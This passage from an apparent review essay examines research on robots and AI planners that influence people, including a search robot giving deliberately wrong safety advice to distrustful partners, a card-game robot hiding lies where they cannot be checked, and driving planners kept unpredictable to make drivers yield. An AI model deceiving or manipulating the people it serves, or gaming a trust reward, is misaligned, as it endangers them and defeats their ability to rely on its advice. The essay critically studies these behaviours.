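The researchers compared opaque robots with transparent ones, which received a bonus for revealing their type. In an online study, 30 people shared control of a simulated car with a robot for three steps at a time, and scored higher with the opaque robots (p < 0.05). Another 13 people then built towers with a real robot arm. They identified the robot's type 75 per cent of the time with transparent robots and 48 per cent with opaque ones, no better than guessing. They still scored higher with the opaque robots (p < 0.001). Neither group clearly preferred one kind of robot.

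The scoring helps explain this result. The team gained 0.5 points each time the person and the robot picked the same block and lost 0.5 each time they picked different ones. A taller block added only 0.1. A robot that always chose the same block was easy to match, so the person had little to gain from finding out whether it could lift a taller one. If tall towers had been worth more, hiding the ability to build them would have lost the team more points.

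A designer who asked only for a high team score could therefore get a robot that hides what it can do. Its partner benefits during the short task but may start the next one with a wrong idea of the robot's abilities, and the robot's strength might matter there.

### How people judge such robots

People may mind being misled even when it does them little harm. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, gave each of 498 people one of three short stories about a robot. In one, a robot in a shop helps a worker called Anita carry a couch. It complains that it will be sore tomorrow, though it cannot feel anything. Anita tells it to stop and asks a colleague to take over.

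The story is a case of unintended influence, since the robot's remarks were meant to build good relationships with the staff but ended up moving work to a person. Readers' approval averaged −39.3 on a scale from −100 to 100, and they rated the robot's deceptiveness at 60.4 out of 100. Most saw nobody else in the story as deceptive, and only 21 of about 166 said the robot's programmer or creator was.

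Rosero and colleagues distinguish pretending to have a state, as the couch robot does, from concealing an ability. Readers rated concealment worse, with an average approval of −74.6 and a deceptiveness rating of 78.3. But the example of concealment was a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a guest in a holiday home, and readers may have objected mainly to the filming. The plate robot also conceals an ability, but its effect on the person is much more like the couch robot's.

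### Paying for honesty

A small weight on the person's interests stops the robot from bluffing about the plates. If the robot adds λ times the person's payoff to its own, carrying all four plates is worth 2.4 + 4λ and bluffing is worth 2.8 + 2λ. The robot therefore carries all four once λ is above 0.2, which corresponds to a social value orientation of about 11 degrees. But the same weight makes pulling the table away more attractive, because the person also gains from that. The weight protects people from losses but does not stop the robot from misleading them whenever its model predicts that they will benefit.

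Li and colleagues' more direct remedy lets designers add a term to the informed agent's cost that grows with the squared error in the others' estimates of its objective. This allows the robot to correct a mistaken belief, unlike a penalty for any change in people's beliefs. When the term had a high weight in a test with two robot arms lifting a pot, the informed arm exaggerated its movement so that the other could tell sooner which handle it was going for.

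In the plate example with the uniform prior, a trusting person's estimate after the bluff is 2/3, which gives a squared error of about 0.218. If the robot carries two plates instead, the person concludes that θ_r is between 0 and 1/3. Their average estimate is then 1/6, and the squared error is about 0.001. An error term applied once, after the first step, outweighs the robot's gain of 0.4 if the term's weight is above about 1.85.

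How this honesty affects the robot and the person depends on the task. With the plates, the robot loses 0.4, the person gains 2 and the fourth plate reaches the table. In the study by Sagheb and colleagues, the transparent robots had a similar incentive, a bonus for revealing what they could do, but both the robot and the person scored lower.

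## A robot that lowers a person's trust to get its way

Losey and Sadigh's plate robot gained from a person who took its actions at face value, but a robot can also gain from being distrusted. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that shared a goal with a distrustful person but gave that person wrong advice on purpose. It did this only when its model of human responses predicted that the person would do the opposite of its advice.

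### Searching a town for threats

In the simulation, a person and a robot search 15 sites, one after another. The robot scans each site first and recommends that the person either put on heavy protective gear or go in without it. The person then decides. Before the mission, an intelligence report gives both of them a rough estimate of the danger at each site, but the robot's scan is usually more accurate.

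The task reward counts the person's health loss with a weight of 1 and the time taken with a weight of 0.2. With the researchers' values, each site costs the team:

| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Wearing the gear is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a threat is above about 47 per cent.

The trust model keeps a count α of good experiences with the robot and a count β of bad ones. The expected level of trust is

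t = α / (α + β).

α rises by 10 if the robot's recommendation matches what is in the site, and β rises by 20 if it doesn't. For example, with α at 50 and β at 100, trust is 0.33. A correct recommendation raises it to 0.375, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.294.

Reasonable evidence supports a rule of this kind. The rule comes from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), where it predicted most participants' reported trust well. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) found that 91 people followed the expected pattern, while 25 stayed distrustful throughout and 14 had trust that swung up and down. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* supports giving failures more weight, because it found that people relied less on a machine's recommendations after its accuracy dropped, and their reliance did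 not fully recover when the accuracy did.

### Ignoring advice or doing the opposite

Guo and colleagues compare two models of how trust affects behaviour. In both, the person follows the robot's recommendation with probability t. In the disuse model, they otherwise use their own judgement, which here means wearing the gear with a probability equal to the danger in the intelligence report. In the reverse-psychology model, they otherwise do the opposite of the recommendation.

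Suppose the robot is certain that a site is safe. Under the reverse-psychology model, the expected costs are

- correct advice (no gear): 6t + 50(1 − t) = 50 − 44t
- wrong advice (gear): 50t + 6(1 − t) = 6 + 44t

At a trust level of 1/3, the robot's cost is 35.3 if it gives correct advice and 20.7 if it gives wrong advice. The robot recommends the gear because it expects the person not to wear it.

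Lying at one safe site also makes a lie at the next more effective. Wrong advice at the first site lowers trust to 0.294, so the robot's cost for giving wrong advice at the second is only 18.9. If the robot is honest at the first site, trust rises to 0.375. Its best option at the second site is still to lie, but its cost there is then 22.5. The total cost over both sites is 39.6 if the robot lies from the start and 57.8 if it is honest first.

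The robot may even create new distrust. If α and β are both 75, trust is 0.5 and both kinds of advice have a cost of 28. Correct advice raises trust to 0.531 and lowers the cost at the next safe site to 26.6, while wrong advice lowers trust to 0.441 and that cost to 25.4. Failures change trust more than successes do, so wrong advice moves trust away from the unhelpful middle faster. Guo and colleagues found that the robot would give wrong advice even when trust was slightly above 0.5, except at the last site, where it had no later site to plan for.

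In the disuse model, what the person does when they ignore the robot does not depend on its advice. At a safe site, wrong advice therefore yields 44t less reward than correct advice, and the robot never gains by lying. The task reward is the same under both response models, so the manipulation comes entirely from the response model. A designer could check every term of the reward without finding anything wrong.

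Under the disuse model, the value of trust depends on which estimate of the danger the planner treats as more accurate. The person's trust was valuable at first because the planner favored the robot's own estimate. When the researchers made the planner treat the intelligence report as correct instead, low trust became more valuable, since the person would then rely on the report.

### Paying the robot to gain trust

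To stop the manipulation, Guo and colleagues add a bonus λ(k) to the reward whenever the robot's recommendation at site k raises trust:

λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)).

The bonus is worth 30.2 at the first site, 6.1 at the fifth and 0.04 at the last. The robot is meant to build trust early and concentrate on the task later.

The less the person trusts the robot, the larger the bonus must be to keep the robot honest. At a site that is certainly safe, a robot that considers only that site needs a bonus of more than 44(1 − 2t), where t is the person's trust. This threshold is 14.7 when trust is 1/3 and 44 when trust is zero. If the robot also plans for a second safe site, the threshold at trust 1/3 rises to 18.2. In this example, the bonus is large enough at the first site but not at the fifth. In the simulation, the robot likewise gave honest advice at most trust levels early in the mission but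 still manipulated the person at the last site.

The researchers ran 10,000 missions for each combination of settings. These are the average results for a robot with accurate sensors and a person whose trust started at 0.33:

| Robot expects the person to | Person actually does | Cost, final trust (task reward only) | Cost, final trust (with bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the opposite | The opposite | 768, 0.22 | 833, 0.35 |
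| Do the opposite | Ignores advice | 809, 0.22 | 763, 0.35 |
| Ignore advice | The opposite | 878, 0.48 | 877, 0.48 |
| Ignore advice | Ignores advice | 711, 0.48 | 713, 0.48 |

If the person really does the opposite of advice they reject, the bonus raises the mission cost by 8.5 per cent, and trust ends about where it began. If the person only ignores the advice, the bonus lowers the cost by 46 points, because the robot's lies don't work on them. When the person does the opposite but trust starts at 0.67, the bonus raises the cost only from 798 to 801, and final trust rises from 0.60 to 0.63. So the bonus adds little to the mission cost when people already trust the robot, and adds the most when the robot's incentive to manipulate them is strongest.

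Even an honest robot did not end up very highly trusted. It can estimate the danger well but cannot know whether a threat is present. Because the danger levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its best guess is right about three times in four. Failures count double, so trust drifts towards 0.6.

### A limit on the lost reward

The 2021 bonus came with no rule for choosing its size. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, let the designer choose ε, the largest loss of task reward they will accept, and work out the bonus from that. They give every trust state a value Φ, called its potential, and after each site pay the robot

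γ · Φ(new state) − Φ(old state),

where γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in their simulation, which makes later rewards count for less. Over N sites, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted payments add up to

γ^N · Φ(final state) − Φ(initial state).

Every plan starts from the same state, so the payments can favour one plan over another only through the final state. Let J be a plan's expected task reward, P the best plan for the task alone and P′ the best plan once the payments count. Since P′ has the higher total,

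J(P) − J(P′) ≤ γ^N · (expected final Φ under P′ − expected final Φ under P).

If the possible final values of Φ differ by no more than ε/γ^N, the robot loses at most ε. The researchers make Φ proportional to α and scale it so that its final value differs by exactly ε/γ^N between getting every recommendation right and getting none right.

They tested the method on the same search task, with a first site that the robot rated as 6 per cent dangerous. With ε at zero, the robot switched to wrong advice once trust fell below about one half. With ε at 30, it stayed honest at somewhat lower levels of trust, and with ε at 300 it was honest in most cases. The loss always stayed within ε, but 300 is a generous limit. At a penalty of 50 per site, the total for a 15-site mission is only about 400 after discounting, so the designer had to accept a possible loss of most of that amount to get a robot that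 was usually honest.

The theorem limits how much task reward the robot gives up, but it doesn't guarantee honesty or any particular level of trust. It assumes that the number of sites is fixed, that the robot finds the best plan, and that the person follows a fixed rule that the robot knows. In the search task, the robot must also know the person's current trust and how quickly it changes. If real people respond differently from the model, the limit holds only for the simulated person.

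### Trust the robot has not earned

In both papers, trust rises only when the robot's recommendation proves right, so a bonus for trust rewards being right. This discourages lying, but the advice most likely to prove right is not always the best advice. Suppose that an unprotected injury carries a penalty of 600 instead of 100, and that the robot puts the danger at 10 per cent. For a person who always follows its advice, the average penalty is 51.1 with the gear and 66.4 without it, so the robot should recommend the gear. But "no gear" will prove right nine times in ten. With the first-site bonus of 30.2, the expected bonus is 27.2 for recommending no gear and 3.0 for recommending the gear. That difference of 24.2 outweighs the 15.3 difference in average penalty, so a robot considering only this site would send the person in unprotected to look reliable.

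*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem in simulation. Trust was generally low when the robot and the person were both extremely cautious, even though they wanted the same thing. The robot planned for what might happen, but the person judged it by the actual outcome, so its caution often looked like a mistake.

A robot can also protect trust by lying only where nobody will find out. Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, simulated a card game in which an opponent puts cards face down and may lie about them. A robot that knows the truth advises its teammate whether to challenge. If the teammate challenges, the players turn over the cards and the teammate learns whether the advice was good. If the teammate doesn't challenge, the cards stay hidden and the teammate's trust in the robot doesn't change.

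When the reward covered only the game, the robot successfully used reverse psychology 3,484 times when the opponent was cheating and the resulting challenge would expose the robot's bad advice. It did so 454 times when the opponent was honest and the cards stayed hidden. Yu and colleagues then added a reward for trust that applied when trust was low. The exposed cases fell to 192, but the hidden ones rose to 1,468. The robot deceived its teammate less often overall, but the teammate could not see 88 per cent of the deception that remained. At low trust, the teammate also judged the opponent correctly only 42 per cent of the time, down from 73 per cent and below the 53 per cent achieved with random advice.

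Yu and colleagues regard the hidden lies as a good balance between trust and performance, but the lies look more like specification gaming, with trust as a proxy reward for honesty.

Real people's trust is even easier to win without earning it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. In an experiment where the students never learned the right answers, a model that had argued for four wrong answers persuaded 89 per cent of them on the fifth question, compared with 90 per cent for a model that had been right four times. Across the four experiments, the odds of persuading someone who disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when the model's first message included flattery, though the flattery may not have been the cause. A robot rewarded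 for people's reported trust could therefore learn to flatter them instead of improving its advice.

The 2023 method also lets a designer reward movement towards a chosen level of trust, so the robot could at least avoid pushing trust as high as possible. Someone would still have to work out how much trust the robot deserves.

### What distrustful people do with advice

The robot's lies would work only if people who distrust advice do the opposite. Guo and colleagues support this model by citing psychology research on people who ask for the opposite of what they want. That research shows that people try the tactic, but it is weaker evidence that the tactic works on someone who distrusts them.

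Jones and colleagues also tested advisers with a bad record that students knew about. After giving four wrong answers, each followed by the correct one, the model still persuaded 61 per cent of students on a question they had been unsure about, compared with 95 per cent for a model that had always been right. In another experiment, where students had answered the last question confidently and correctly, the model with the bad record persuaded 21 per cent and the one that had always been right persuaded 67 per cent. The model always disagreed with the student on the last question, so students who kept their answer may have either ignored its advice or deliberately gone against it, but the 61 per cent who were persuaded did neither.

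Other studies suggest that people ignore advisers they distrust. In *Neural representations of honesty predict future trust behavior*, people gave less weight to what dishonest advisers told them, apparently because they thought it uninformative. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise describes users with low trust as more likely to disregard an AI's help. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found little sign that people do the opposite of what an AI advises out of irritation at being contradicted. Acceptance of AI advice fell more among people whom the AI had contradicted less often.

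None of these studies directly compares ignoring the robot's advice with doing the opposite, and some people probably do the opposite some of the time. But Guo's collaborators have moved away from assuming that distrustful people do so. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) used the reverse-psychology model, together with a bonus for trust, to plan a robot's advice to 45 people, and they ended by calling for other models to be considered. In their 2024 simulations, the simulated people who distrusted the robot mostly chose whatever seemed best to them.

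A robot that expects distrustful people to do the opposite of what it recommends will tell them to enter a site without protective gear when it has detected a threat there. This is dishonest, and if people mostly ignore advice they distrust, it is also dangerous, because anyone who still follows the advice goes in unprotected. *Adjust for Trust* suggests a safer response to low trust, which is to give the person more information supporting the recommendation.

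## Repeated encounters: influence that fades, and robots that stay unpredictable to keep it

A planner that predicts people's reactions usually treats their reaction to a given behaviour as fixed. That may be accurate enough for two drivers who meet once, but someone who commutes among cars running the same software in effect meets the same driver every day and learns how it behaves. Sagheb and colleagues, whose 2025 paper supplied the two-part definition of influence, began by measuring how long a leader-follower planner keeps its influence over drivers.

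### Drivers who stop yielding

Ten people drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, and 45 others took part online. Everyone met a robot car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The online participants watched the start of each encounter and then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. People's scores rose as they got further along the road and fell if they crashed or drove off it.

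The robot car's reward at each moment was

r_R = −v_H − 10 · (1 if the cars collide, otherwise 0),

where v_H is the person's speed. In the planner's model, the driver gained from speed and lost 100 points in a crash, so the planner expected drivers to go to great lengths to avoid one.

Sagheb and colleagues say the aim is to keep drivers at a safe speed, but the reward formula contains no speed limit. The car gets a higher reward when a driver stops than when they drive at a legal speed, and a still higher one when they reverse. The reward is a proxy for safe driving, and a car that maximised it on a real road would obstruct careful drivers as well as reckless ones.

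At first the car slowed people down. But by the last encounter, the online participants passed it significantly more often than in the first (p < 0.001), and the ten drivers got significantly further along the road (p < 0.001). The online participants had learned to ignore the car, and the drivers had learned to anticipate and get around it. The online results for the roundabout did not change significantly, because people rarely yielded there even at the start. They may have thought they had right of way.

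The drivers had practised without the robot car until they consistently scored like experts, so most of the change probably came from what they learned about the robot car. But they were playing for points and could not get hurt. On a real road, people might take much longer to find out whether a car that cuts in will back off.

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had already reported this experiment and the drone study described below, so the two papers count as one source of evidence for both studies.

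### Learning how people change

A robot can try to learn how the other party's behaviour changes from one encounter to the next. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) does this with a hidden-strategy model, which assumes that the other party follows one strategy throughout an encounter and may switch before the next. One neural network, the encoder, takes the record of the last encounter and outputs eight numbers, z, that represent the other party's next strategy. A second network, the decoder, uses z to predict what the robot will observe and how much reward it will get. Training both networks to predict accurately makes z capture whatever about the other party affects the robot's observations and reward.

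A reinforcement learning program then looks for behaviour that maximises the reward over many encounters, with later ones counting for less. The reward has no term for influence. But what the robot does now affects the next z, so it can get more reward overall by doing worse in one encounter if that gives it a more convenient opponent in the next.

In one simulation, the robot had to reach a hidden target on a circle. The target moved a little clockwise if the robot ended the encounter inside the circle, and a little anticlockwise if it ended outside. A version of the robot that optimized only for the current encounter followed the target accurately. The full version stopped short or overshot on purpose, which kept the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point. Xie and colleagues say the robot "traps" the other agent.

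They also had a robot arm defend a goal in air hockey against another arm that always aimed away from the last block. The defending arm blocked 91 per cent of the last 100 shots, compared with 44 per cent for a robot that did not model strategies. It also received a bonus for blocking on the left, and got its opponent to shoot left 41 per cent of the time, up from about a third. The researchers wanted to test this robot on people, but it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle and missed people's less precise shots. A version that predicted strategies without trying to influence them blocked 29 of 40 shots by a human expert.

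In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) found evidence of such influence on people. Their method allows for people who adapt in different ways, and whose way of adapting changes. In a computer game of tag, 22 people hid on the edge of a circle while a virtual robot tried to reach them, for 15,000 rounds in total. The robot caught people 37 per cent more often with this method than with Xie and colleagues' method. In the last 1,000 rounds, it also got people to hide significantly more often than the older method did in the upper half of the circle, where it started each round and could reach them sooner. The robot's reward was just minus its distance from the person, so the influence on where people hid came entirely from the optimisation.

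Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on recordings of pairs of people playing a cooking game. Soups made only from tomatoes earned double. When its human partner headed for the onions, the agent stood in the way until the partner seemed to be going for tomatoes, then went back to its own work. The agent outscored simpler agents when paired with people, but scored about the same as them with a scripted partner that always took onions, so its advantage came from changing what people did.

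This influence helped the team score. But Hong and colleagues warn that an agent that influences people while pursuing the wrong objective can make them do worse. For example, an agent that was wrong about which soup customers wanted would block the right ingredient just as persistently.

### Fast strategies and slow dispositions

The framework that Sagheb and colleagues proposed in 2025 gives the person two hidden properties. The strategy z changes quickly and determines what the person does now. The disposition φ changes slowly and determines how the person's strategy responds to the robot:

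z_next = g_s(s, a_R, a_H, z, φ)

φ_next = g_l(s, a_R, a_H, φ)

Here s is the current situation, and a_R and a_H are the robot's and the person's actions. If a robot car merges in front of a driver and the driver slows down, that is a change in z. If the car does this every morning, φ may change too, and the driver then responds to the same merge by speeding up to close the gap.

The planner observes s but has to infer z and φ from what the person does. It keeps a probability for each combination of z and φ and looks for the actions with the highest expected reward over the whole series of encounters. The leader-follower planner is a simplified version without φ, and Xie and colleagues' method is a simplified version in which φ never changes.

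Sagheb and colleagues first tested the full planner on a simulated driver who began as a follower. If the robot car had merged in front of this driver in more than three of the last six encounters, the driver started acting as a leader. A crash turned them back into a follower. Over 100 encounters, the full planner kept the driver slower and had fewer collisions than the leader-follower planner.

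A planner that learns a rule like this can limit how often the car merges so that the driver keeps yielding. Designers could use the same model to see that their cars were making drivers aggressive, but the planner uses it only to keep the car's reward high.

### A drone that keeps people guessing

The full planner needs too much computation for many real tasks, so Sagheb and colleagues derived a one-step version. It looks ahead to a single change in the person's beliefs, and φ now stands for the person's estimate of the robot's own objective. The robot maximises

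ordinary reward + λ · H(φ_next),

where H is entropy and the designer sets λ. Sadigh's probing car received a bonus for reducing its own uncertainty about a driver. This robot receives one for increasing a person's uncertainty about the robot.

In the 2022 paper, Sagheb and colleagues are more explicit about what the person is uncertain about. They write that robots "may mislead humans", for example about whether the robot really wants to avoid collisions. The robot's objective does penalise collisions, so the extra term rewards the robot for raising doubt about something true that a person nearby needs to know.

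People yield when in doubt because a collision is much worse than a delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing first saves someone 3 seconds and that they would give up 100 seconds to avoid being hit. They should let the robot go first if they think there is more than a 3 per cent chance that it won't stop. But entropy is highest at 50 per cent, so the entropy term keeps rewarding the robot for adding doubt well beyond the level at which the person would yield.

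An experiment tested this with a real drone and eleven people, ten of them men. They walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while the drone repeatedly crossed their path. The drone's reward was its forward speed minus a penalty for collisions. Each person had 25 encounters with the leader-follower version, which always backed off when someone came within a fixed distance. They had another 25 with the one-step version, which switched unpredictably between backing off at a shorter distance and at a longer one.

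The one-step drone spent significantly less time reversing (p < 0.001), which Sagheb and colleagues take as a sign that people yielded to it more. That is plausible, but time spent reversing measures the drone's behavior rather than people's. A drone that sometimes backs off only at the last moment may reverse less even if people walk as before. The evidence that the leader-follower drone lost influence was also weak. It reversed more in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but not significantly (p = 0.09).

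### Sixty encounters with each car

The last study tested the full planner on 20 college-age drivers, 16 of them men. In a simulator, each person met each of three robot cars 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for a total of 180 trials. One car used the leader-follower planner, another used the same planner with random noise added to its steering and acceleration, and the third used the full planner. All three had the reward from the first study, which increases when the car slows people down.

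All three cars slowed people at first. Drivers gradually found ways around the influence of the leader-follower car and the noisy car. The full planner kept drivers significantly slower than the other two did in both settings (p < 0.001), and it could still cross in front of people at the end of the 30 intersection encounters. It had significantly fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection and about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

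Drivers found the full planner's car harder to predict than the leader-follower car (p < 0.05) and the noisy car (p < 0.001), and felt that they had to change their own driving more with it. The ratings suggest that noise failed because it left the car's plan unchanged, while the full planner could change the plan itself. If a car always pulls in front of people, a driver can learn to expect that and ignore the wobble in its steering.

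These results are less certain than the statistics make them look, because the statistical tests on driving treat hundreds of encounters as independent. The encounters came from only 20 people, who were learning as they went.

In this study, the designers rewarded the car for getting people to drive more slowly, and it also became unpredictable, although the reward has no term for that. This happened because a planner that models how people adapt can gain by avoiding patterns they could learn. The drone's designers explicitly added a reward for uncertainty, so the driving result is the better example of unintended influence. The researchers expected the car's unpredictability and were pleased with it, but an engineer who copied their reward and planner would get it without having asked for it.

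### Trading influence against trust

Participants in the driving study were asked whether they could predict the car, but not whether they trusted it or felt comfortable. Mun and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the 2025 framework, address trust in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, published in July 2026. They argue that unpredictability reduces safety margins and trust, and they propose a controller that balances influence against trust while a robot car merges into a person's lane.

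BAIT also has two hidden variables, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly. The fast one is how much the driver currently cares about progress compared with safety. The slow one, φ, is how the driver sees the robot car, from 0 (sure to push in) to 1 (sure to give way). The controller keeps 20 guesses about φ and, for each one, 50 guesses about the driver's priorities. It gives more weight to the guesses that best explain what the driver does.

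Every candidate plan then gets a belief cost:

β · (influence cost) + (1 − β) · (trust cost).

At β = 1 the car pursues only influence, and at β = 0 only trust. The influence cost is low when the driver is unsure what the car will do and, to a lesser extent, when they think it will push in. The trust cost is low when the driver is sure and, to a lesser extent, when they think it will give way. With the weights in the simulations and H as the entropy of φ, the two costs are

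influence cost = 0.8 · (1 − H)² + 0.2 · φ²

trust cost = 0.9 · H² + 0.1 · (1 − φ)².

They apply only when the cars are within 25 metres of each other and the robot car is ahead. The controller separately rejects any plan with too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge. Treating φ as the driver's estimate of the chance that the car will give way, the costs are:

| Driver's estimate that the car will give way | Influence cost | Trust cost |
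|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The trust cost mainly measures how predictable a car is, with a small allowance for how accommodating it is. It is therefore nearly the same for a car that will almost certainly push in as for one that will almost certainly give way, even though a driver who can predict exactly how a car will cut them off may not trust it.

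BAIT's adaptive version switches between the two extremes, pursuing influence and pursuing trust. After an encounter, it pursues influence if fewer than 60 per cent of its last five merges succeeded, or if the driver seems to expect it to give way (φ above 0.7). Otherwise, it returns to pursuing trust.

### Simulated drivers who turn cautious when unsure

Mun and colleagues ran 30 simulations of 20 merges each and measured the simulated driver's progress, which was lower when the driver yielded more. Average progress was about 1,534 with the influence version, 1,958 with the trust version and 1,963 with a third version that was predictable but assertive. The third version's objective favoured drivers being sure it would push in. The researchers conclude that influence depends on predictability, and that it matters little whether drivers expect the car to push in or give way.

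The simulated drivers were programmed to behave this way. They turned cautious when the entropy of their belief was above 0.75, which corresponds to an estimated probability between roughly 21 and 79 per cent that the car would give way. They turned aggressive when the entropy stayed below 0.70 for six steps, whether they were sure the car would give way or sure it would push in. Most real drivers who were certain that a car was about to move into their lane would presumably brake, so the poor result for the predictable, assertive car is weak evidence about real traffic.

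The first rule rests on the earlier findings of Sagheb and colleagues, and other research supports it only in part. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant complained that an automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Some drivers became more careful with such cars, keeping a larger distance or waiting for the other vehicle to act, but participants were split almost evenly between different ways of responding. A car that relies on people's uncertainty to make them yield could be dangerous around those who respond differently.

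### What thirty drivers thought

Thirty people then drove in the same simulated merge, with 20 encounters for each of the three main versions. They got furthest with the trust version, and further over time as they learned that it would yield. With the adaptive version they made significantly less progress (p < 0.01), about as little as with the influence version. These are the median ratings on a seven-point scale:

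| Version | Trust | Comfort | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Influence | 2 | 2 | 5 |

People trusted the adaptive car significantly more than the influence car. But the adaptive car's median rating was 3, below the middle of the scale, so the typical driver still did not trust it to behave safely. The adaptive car kept its influence on drivers, but it made them as tense as the influence car did.

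The trust version did earn more trust, which gives some support to its cost as a proxy for trust. But it also let people go first most often, so the ratings cannot show whether people liked being able to predict the car or just liked getting their way. A predictable, assertive car would have helped separate the two, but Mun and colleagues tried that version only on simulated drivers. The study therefore shows that people take advantage of a car that predictably yields, but not that a car has to be unpredictable to avoid this.

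The adaptive version was also tested on a small electric vehicle, which merged ten times in front of a human-driven one, whose driver consistently yielded. This shows that the controller runs fast enough for a real car, but a driver in a planned test has little reason to contest a merge.

### The case that polite robots get exploited

The researchers justify these drawbacks by arguing that people exploit a robot that always gives way. Mun and colleagues mention drivers who refuse to let a hesitant car merge and pedestrians who insist on going first. If such a robot meets enough of these people, it makes no progress, and its passengers and the traffic behind it lose time.

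Some evidence from outside simulators supports this. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field test in which 18 people accepted smaller gaps near automated cars than near human-driven ones. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* reports similar results from a field experiment whose researchers attributed them to drivers exploiting the car's defensive driving. Another study described in the lane-changing paper found that drivers treated automated cars differently only if they could recognise them, which suggests that people respond to the cars' reputation as well as to the movements they see. In the driving-simulator study *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026), drivers' responses differed significantly depending on whether an automated car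 yielded, refused to yield or adjusted to them.

The clearest experiment is in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019). In an online game, a person and a robot car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and the closer car had right of way. People earned 13 cents per round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. A person who was further away could "bully" the robot by driving onto the bridge anyway, because the robot would back off to avoid a crash.

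Eighteen people played 20 rounds against a car that was always cautious. Sixteen of them bullied it, all of them more than once. One said they had done whatever was in their own interest because the car was "completely submissive". Only 32 per cent of this group described their own driving as fair.

Another 37 people faced a car that responded to bullying by driving onto the bridge in the next round and blocking it for about 18 seconds, so that the person could earn no more than 2 cents. Cooper and colleagues found this behaviour by solving a leader-follower game in which the car chooses the best strategy for itself among those that keep the person's reward at or below a limit. Without the limit, the car's best strategy was to bully the person in every round, as a selfish planner would.

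In the simplified version of the game that the researchers solved, a person earned about 12 cents if the car yielded and 10 if it went first. Bullying the car therefore earned a person about 2 cents more but cost them at least 8 in the next round. Of the 31 people in the punished group who bullied the car at least once, 14 stopped after the first time, compared with none of the 16 who did so in the cautious group (p = 0.0016). Of everyone in the punished group, 73 per cent described their own driving as fair, and 85 per cent still thought the car's driving was fair.

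### Who pays for the robot's efficiency

"Exploitation" implies that the robot was entitled to what people took from it. It was in Cooper and colleagues' game, where people crossed when it was the car's turn. In BAIT's simulation, the robot car was moving into a lane that a person was already using, and traffic rules generally require the car changing lanes to give way. A driver who keeps their speed there may be unhelpful, but they take nothing the car was entitled to. The word fits Sagheb and colleagues' driving studies even less well, because their car gained only from slowing drivers down, and people who got past it were refusing to be slowed.

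The robots in these studies strained people as well as delaying them. A driver facing an unreadable car has to watch it closely and prepare for a move that may never come. The courtesy term of Sun and colleagues would penalize the car for the delay, but it would miss this strain unless the model of the person's objective also penalized uncertainty. The robot's influence also depends on people fearing a collision that its planner is designed to avoid. Carroll and colleagues count covertness as a mark of manipulation, and a robot that hides its aims to keep people yielding is covert about what they would need to know to resist.

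Punishment avoids much of this, because cautious drivers lose nothing and bullies can learn the rule. The car honked while a person bullied it and throughout the punishing round, and Cooper and colleagues found that people did not understand its behaviour without the horn. One participant wrote that a single slow round was enough to see that barging ahead gained them nothing. Making people uncertain, by contrast, works only until they learn what the robot will do.

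Punishment would be harder to use on a real road than in the game, where the same person always came back for the next round. After one driver forced a car to give way on a real bridge, the car would probably meet someone else next, and blocking that driver for 18 seconds would punish an innocent person and everyone queuing behind them. Cars could share records of individual drivers, but that would mean tracking people wherever they drive. A simpler approach would be for the car to take its turn whenever it has right of way and can do so safely, give way otherwise, and signal clearly which it is about to do. Drivers could predict it perfectly and would still gain little by testing it, as long as it didn't back down every time someone tried to force their way through.

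## Traffic control and driving rewards that leave people out

Most of the planners described so far use an explicit model to predict people's reactions. A reinforcement learning program can learn without one. If it trains among simulated drivers who react to it, it keeps any behavior that raises its reward, even if the gain comes from those reactions. How the program treats people depends heavily on the reward its designers chose.

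### Raising the average speed by blocking a ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied this with a traffic simulator called Flow. Most of its cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A neural network controls the acceleration of each remaining car, using the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind.

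In the main scenario, cars merge from a ramp onto a highway. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded the network for high average speed. The substitution looks harmless because faster traffic usually gets people home sooner.

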